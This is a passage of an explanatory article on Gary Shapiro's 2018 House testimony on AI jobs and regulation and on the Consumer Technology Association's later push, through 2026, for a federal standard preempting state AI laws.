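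The economic figure came from *Sizing the Prize* (2017), a report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The report estimated that AI could make world output in 2030 up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, higher than it would be if AI made no further progress. The estimate covers output in that year alone, although Shapiro's "by 2030" might suggest a running total of gains up to then. It also isn't a forecast of the AI industry's sales.

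PwC expected $6.6 trillion to come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying more because products were better or more personalized. The consumer figure depends heavily on assumptions about what people will want. PwC expected China to gain the most, about $7 trillion, compared with $3.7 trillion for North America, which would have supported Shapiro's warning about Chinese competition. But PwC did not compare strict rules with light ones, so its forecast can't show how much of the gain a given law would put at risk.

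### How many jobs

Kelly had opened the hearing by citing a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that up to a third of American and German workers might need new occupations, and a 2013 Oxford study that put 47 percent of American employment at risk. Shapiro answered in his written statement with lower estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD had found that 14 percent of jobs in its member countries were "highly automatable" and another 32 percent were likely to change, with 13 million American jobs at risk. Shapiro acknowledged that other studies gave higher estimates and called the OECD's numbers "by no means insignificant".

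In both the Oxford and OECD figures, a job is at high risk if the estimated probability that machines could do it is above 70 percent. The figures differ mainly in how they define a job. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote the Oxford study, had experts judge whether machines could do 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They gave everyone in the same occupation the same risk. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, who wrote the OECD study, used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did at work. Two bookkeepers can have very different jobs if one spends half the week advising clients, and many people in "automatable" occupations turned out to do a lot of work that machines could not.

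The OECD figure is therefore the better measure of what machines could do, but the 32 percent of jobs that Shapiro described as changing also had a substantial risk of automation, between 50 and 70 percent. Together with the 14 percent, this means nearly half of all jobs were more likely than not to be automatable. The share at high risk was lower than average in the United States, where 13 million jobs were roughly a tenth of the total. Both studies assumed that creative and social tasks would be hard for machines, which was reasonable before language models could write and program. Neither study predicted how many people would be out of work, because that also depends on costs, demand and what new jobs appear.

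Shapiro wrote that "many more new jobs will be created" than lost, but he had an estimate only for the losses. He told Kelly that the work most likely to disappear was unpleasant or unsafe, and described people making pizza dough in a cold, sterile room for a delivery company. Those workers presumably need the pay, even if nobody wants the job.

Buchanan was less sure that new work would arrive in time. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he cited two studies that he recalled were by MIT economists. He said that new jobs quickly replace lost ones in theory, but that in practice, "at least in that one instance", this had not happened right away. He thought repetitive work would be automated first, including some that takes real intellectual effort, and that self-driving cars could later threaten taxi drivers, carmakers and their suppliers.

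Clark's objection was more practical. New jobs would not appear in the same places as the lost ones, and he knew of no good economic model for predicting how many jobs a manufacturing region would lose if he put a new industrial robot there. Without such predictions, he told Kelly, the government could not direct retraining money where it would make a difference. He somewhat overstated the problem. In 2017 Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo had estimated almost exactly this effect for American regions between 1990 and 2007, and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points. But they were measuring the effects of robots installed years earlier, and Clark wanted warnings early enough to act on.

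### Training, apprenticeships and immigration

When Kelly asked what the country should invest in, Shapiro began with retraining. He wanted to find out which programs had worked and copy them, and to try new ones because old methods would often fail. He suggested incentives to help unemployed people who lived far from open jobs move closer to them. He also wanted more apprenticeships and more respect for technical work, as in Germany, and said a four-year degree was not a good investment for every American. He did not say what any of this would cost or who should pay.

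Shapiro's written agenda also called for more skilled immigration, especially of foreigners educated at American universities, and a more diverse technology workforce. He argued that a diverse team was less likely to build a biased algorithm by accident. Clark agreed that more kinds of people should be "in the room", but he also proposed checking for bias directly by testing each system on the groups least represented among its users. Immigration and diversity would both give technology companies more people to hire. All four witnesses thought the skills these companies needed were scarce, and Clark said the country needed 10 or 100 times more people who had them. Increasing their number would help employers but do little for a taxi driver replaced by software.

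CTA's own contribution was the 21st Century Workforce Council, whose members included Toyota, Sprint, HP, Panasonic, Sony Electronics and Bosch. CTA had just hired its first vice president of US jobs to staff the council, and briefed the White House on it two days before the hearing. The council was meant to find skilled workers for the industry and work out how to train Americans for new roles. *CTA's Gary Shapiro Testifies on AI* (Consumer Technology Association, July 2018) listed the council and the hire among the association's efforts to prepare for AI. Neither Shapiro's statement nor that account set a target for how many people the council should train or place, so it is hard to judge whether it succeeded. In January 2019, CTA and IBM launched a coalition of companies to create more apprenticeships.

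Whether retraining works depends heavily on the program. A large randomized evaluation of the main federal job programs for adults and displaced workers found that one-on-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding money for training brought no further gain within 30 months. Programs that train people for a particular local industry have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviewed randomized trials of several and found substantial, lasting increases in pay. These programs mostly took low-wage workers and screened applicants first, so they may not work as well for a fifty-year-old who has lost a well-paid job. Still, the results support Shapiro's advice to copy what has worked and Clark's point that training has to aim at jobs that exist.

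Choosing those jobs has become harder. Shapiro's examples of skills to teach were customer service and basic programming. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used American payroll records to study employment since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Two of their main examples of occupations highly exposed to AI were customer service and software development. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. If AI caused the decline, it mostly hurt people whom companies never hired, and programs for displaced workers would not reach them.

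Other evidence from the same year showed a much smaller effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that using AI chatbots had made practically no difference to earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations exposed to AI. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents could take over long stretches of office work, and Danish employers may not behave like American ones.

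## From the 2018 report to the fight over state AI laws

Five months after the hearing, Hurd and Kelly (2018) published their conclusions from the series in *Rise of the Machines*, which cited Shapiro three times in 15 pages. They quoted his view that America's "competitive strength is innovation". They cited him for the claim that AI could improve and increase jobs, and supported that claim with the OECD's low estimate of jobs at risk, which he had also used. They named him and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI as favoring privacy rules tailored to each use of AI over a single set for all uses.

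Their approach to regulation was close to Shapiro's. They also used the internet of the 1990s as their precedent, when the federal government mostly left it unregulated. They recommended that the government check whether existing rules covered a risk and dealt with it adequately before considering changes. They also wanted an agreed way to measure the safety and security of AI products before any new regulation.

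Little of this seems to have come from Shapiro. The advice to start from existing rules probably came from the Obama White House's 2016 report, which Hurd and Kelly cited and which gave it in very similar words. Clark made the case for measurement, and Shapiro merely liked the idea. Khosrowshahi of Intel asked for a light touch before Shapiro did.

Hurd and Kelly wanted much more from the government than Shapiro did. They wrote that the country could not keep its lead "absent political leadership from Congress and the Executive Branch", and called for "conscious, direct, and spirited leadership" from the Trump administration. They chiefly recommended steadily increasing federal research spending, and named seven agencies that should get more. They argued that public investment had helped build the American lead. That is probably true, but their figure of $497 billion for 2015 covers all research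 and development in the country, and businesses paid for most of it.

They also recommended that federal, state and local agencies make sure people could inspect the algorithms behind "consequential decisions". They drew on Isbell's testimony, EPIC's letter and ProPublica's reporting on risk scores in the courts. Shapiro had expressed doubts about such scores but proposed no rule for them. The recommendation applied only to government bodies, so a bank or an employer could still keep its algorithm secret.

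Hurd and Kelly did not address safe harbors, skilled immigration or patents. One of their requests became law in January 2019, when the OPEN Government Data Act required agencies to make their non-sensitive data public. They discussed state governments mainly as users of AI. Neither they nor Shapiro suggested that Congress stop states from regulating it.

### How CTA came to want a federal standard

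States began with privacy laws. California adopted a broad one in June 2018, two months after the hearing, and about a dozen states had one by late 2023. In November 2023, Shapiro submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI, privacy and liability. He asked Congress for a comprehensive federal privacy law that would preempt, or displace, state laws (Shapiro 2023, *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*).

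On privacy, Shapiro had changed his mind. Instead of rules tailored to each situation, he now wanted a "uniform, technology-neutral, national standard". He warned that without one the economy would lose more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, is a projection of what a growing collection of state laws would cost businesses. Shapiro did not weigh it against what customers might gain from those laws.

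He also accepted more federal rules for AI than he had in 2018. The month before, CTA had published a national framework under which a company's duties would depend on how risky its system was and whether it had developed the system or was using someone else's. The framework drew partly on a voluntary guide to managing AI risk by the standards agency NIST. A company would get a safe harbor if either it or an outside body certified that the company followed an accepted standard. Self-certification makes Buchanan's worry about weak practices more serious, because a company would judge for itself whether it qualified for the protection.

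Shapiro opposed "novel burdens" on AI development and wanted to shield companies from frivolous lawsuits. He rejected both the Chinese and European approaches to regulation. He did not yet ask Congress to override state laws on AI.

CTA was by then fighting such laws one at a time. In May 2024, in a statement on a Senate plan for AI legislation, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) quoted Shapiro as wanting "a clear national AI policy". CTA also said it had opposed state bills in California, Connecticut and Colorado and endorsed two bipartisan bills in Congress. One would have given researchers access to shared computing power and data. The other would have made companies report on some high-risk systems and certify others, so CTA was willing to support legal duties for AI companies if Congress imposed them.

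The requests grew after Donald Trump returned to office. In early 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked the administration for a policy that "establishes federal primacy" and avoids excessive regulation. That September Kinsey Fabrizio, then CTA's president, testified before the successor to Hurd's subcommittee. Fabrizio urged Congress to stop the enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years while it wrote a national framework (*Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, 2025). Two months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar moratorium from a budget bill.

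Her national framework would set baseline expectations for explaining, documenting and testing AI systems. It would rely on broad principles instead of detailed checklists and protect companies from "opportunistic or speculative lawsuits". She cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of what to avoid, saying it had already led companies to hold back features in Europe. Shapiro had used GDPR as the same kind of example seven years earlier.

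A moratorium helps companies much more than a federal standard that replaces state laws. If Congress paused the state laws and then failed to pass its own, companies would face no AI-specific rules for up to ten years, though general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety would still apply. Companies would also have less reason to help Congress pass a federal law. Shapiro had admitted in 2018 that industry sometimes acts only because it is worried that government will, and by 2025 most of that worry came from the states.

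### The October 2025 wish list

The Consumer Technology Association made its most detailed requests in October 2025, when the White House science office asked which rules were holding AI back. In 22 pages, it again asked for preemption and a moratorium. It wanted a federal privacy law that would not let individuals sue, and it wanted AI companies to be liable only for harm clearly linked to their own actions and to risks they could foresee and control. It opposed a bill that would have made chipmakers build location tracking into their products, arguing that no workable method existed and that foreign customers would fear surveillance. It also repeated some of Shapiro's 2018 requests, including worker training and easier visas for people with AI skills.

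CTA made two requests about NIST's risk guide that fit together badly. It asked the administration to rewrite the guide to match President Trump's priorities, and complained that state bills increasingly used it as a baseline. It also asked that companies following the guide be "deemed compliant for AI governance purposes". That safe harbor's value to the public would depend on what remained in the guide after the revision.

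CTA had also become less supportive of the Federal Trade Commission. In 2018 Shapiro had praised the agency's broad mandate as a reason not to pass new privacy law. Now CTA wanted the agency to concentrate on deception and intentional misuse, and supported a review of its past orders, including those in 2024 cases against companies that had sold people's location data. If Congress had followed Shapiro's earlier advice and left privacy to the FTC, granting this request would have weakened the protection he relied on.

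In the same filing, CTA warned against "premature restrictions" on the use of generative AI in messages to patients. Shapiro did not use that kind of language in his 2018 testimony, although some summaries say he did.

### Whether this was a reversal

Shapiro told Congress in 2018 that AI did not need a top-down federal initiative. In December 2025 he called the federal government "the only body equipped to set nationwide guardrails for AI". CTA's aim had hardly changed between the two statements. Anyone who wanted few rules had good reason to oppose federal action in 2018 and ask for it in 2025. In 2018 there was very little state law on AI, so companies would stay free if Congress did nothing. By 2025, they would have to follow whatever the states passed unless Congress acted.

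Some of the principles changed, though. In 2018 Shapiro did not want AI to be "singled out", but a moratorium on state AI laws singles it out for protection, because states could still pass new laws on other subjects.

He had also cited Virginia's work on internet commerce as a model. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) still credits him with helping to create Virginia internet laws that "became the global standard". CTA could reply that other places copied Virginia, whereas states are now passing different laws all at once. That is a fair argument against conflicting laws, but it doesn't show that states make bad laws.

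CTA's main reason for preemption is the cost to startups. Fabrizio said that every dollar spent on lawyers to interpret conflicting state laws is a dollar not spent on engineers or customer service. The basic logic is sound, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers. It also fits the finding that the smallest websites were among those that lost the most after GDPR.

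But CTA's numbers overstate the problem, because companies don't have to comply with bills that fail. Fabrizio cited more than 1,000 state bills, and by December Shapiro's count was 1,200, of which he said over 100 had passed that year, or about one in twelve. Some of the most prominent state laws also place fewer duties on small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) applies only to developers that train on enormous amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue. Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, excused many companies with fewer than 50 employees from some duties. Startups would still have to find out which laws applied to them, but the largest developers had more to gain from preemption of a law like California's. In 2018 CTA said that 80 percent of its members were small companies. It still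 gave that figure in 2025, but by then it was including mid-sized companies.

### The executive order and its critics

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order in favor of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws, according to ArentFox Schiff's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*. Shapiro welcomed the order the same day. In the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025), he said it would give innovators "breathing room" and complained that the states were creating a "chaotic maze".

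EPIC, which had asked Hurd's subcommittee for algorithmic transparency in 2018, objected to the order's aim and method. Its executive director, Alan Butler, called it "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", according to EPIC's *The Record* (2025). John Davisson, its director of litigation, pointed out that Trump had named no legal authority to preempt state laws. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) added that the order alluded to many of AI's risks but took no specific policy positions on AI.

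Davisson was right about the law. Congress can displace state laws, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power, but a president can't do it by order alone. The task force could sue, and a judge might strike down a particular state law, but lawsuits would be slow and would not create the single standard CTA wanted. CTA seems to have understood this. In January 2026 the Consumer Technology Association (2026) told a House subcommittee that the next step was to "enshrine the national framework", and in March it asked for a standard "passed by Congress and signed into law by the President".

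Five national associations of state and local officials, including those of state legislatures, cities and mayors, defended their record in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* (2025). They said that states had held public hearings, drafted carefully and passed bipartisan laws to protect children, support workers and promote mental health. The opposition to preemption, at least, was bipartisan. More than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress against it the following June, of whom 104 were Democrats and 98 were Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The legislators argued that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly.

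Many of these critics would accept a federal law on AI. They disagree with CTA about whether it should be a floor, which states could add to, or a ceiling, which they couldn't. Over 130 groups asked Congress for "a strong federal floor" in June, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). Shapiro had rejected that approach for privacy in 2023 because companies would still have to deal with different rules in every state. He was right that a floor would not solve that problem. But under a ceiling, people in every state would have only the protection Congress could agree on, so the case for a ceiling depends heavily on how strong the federal law is.

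### Congress in 2026

The White House sent Congress its own framework in March 2026. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) praised it in *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration’s National AI Framework* (2026) and repeated its earlier warnings about China and startups. CTA also agreed that children need special protection and that the government should regulate harmful deepfakes. These concessions were more specific than those Shapiro had made in 2018.

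In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on how companies develop AI for three years but left states free to regulate its use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), Fabrizio, by now chief executive, welcomed the sponsors' work but did not endorse the draft. Its three years were far fewer than the ten she had asked for. The draft would also have done little for a startup that sells hiring software or a customer service chatbot, since many of the state rules such a company worries about concern use.

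Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks taking comments and narrowed the preemption. They introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, with other members on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed this bill, according to Capitol Releases. Its change of position suggests that compromise is possible when Congress preempts less and requires more of companies.

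Senate negotiators were considering a tougher bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also override state AI laws, which would give CTA the single set of rules it had asked for, though not a light-touch one.

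Shapiro was less prominent in these debates. As executive chair of the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) since January 2026, he leads its executive board and remains one of its spokespeople. In *Gary Shapiro* (2026), an October essay for *Fortune* about trade shows, he described his CES role in the past tense ("I ran CES"). CTA continued to make his earlier arguments without him. In a June 2026 statement against an antitrust bill, it again used Europe as a warning and the race with China as a reason not to follow Europe.

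### The company heads and the White House accord

Some leaders of AI companies have asked for more regulation than CTA has. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a new agency to license the most capable AI models. Clark, speaking for OpenAI five years earlier, had not asked for a new regulator. Altman later backed away from the idea, and in 2025 he warned senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would badly damage the American lead in AI.

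Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 as too blunt. He wanted Congress to make the leading developers disclose how they test their models and limit the risks, and he accepted that this national standard could then replace state laws. CTA also wanted a national standard, but Fabrizio wanted to suspend the state laws before Congress had written one. Amodei's approach is safer for the public because the existing protections would stay in place if Congress failed to act.

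Meanwhile, the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A year earlier, CTA had asked the administration to dissolve the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Biden.

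The accord is fairly close to what Shapiro recommended in 2018, which was for the government to name goals and companies to find ways to reach them. It came two weeks after news of the Senate draft, which fits his remark that fear of government action can drive industry to act. The timing alone doesn't prove the draft had any effect, though. But because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't displace any state law.

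Congress had not passed a federal standard by early December 2026, and bills not passed by January 3 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Axios predicted in June that if they won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace the Obernolte-Trahan plan as the basis for legislation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differences between state laws to survive the election, but thought the new Congress could bring both a federal standard and tougher oversight.
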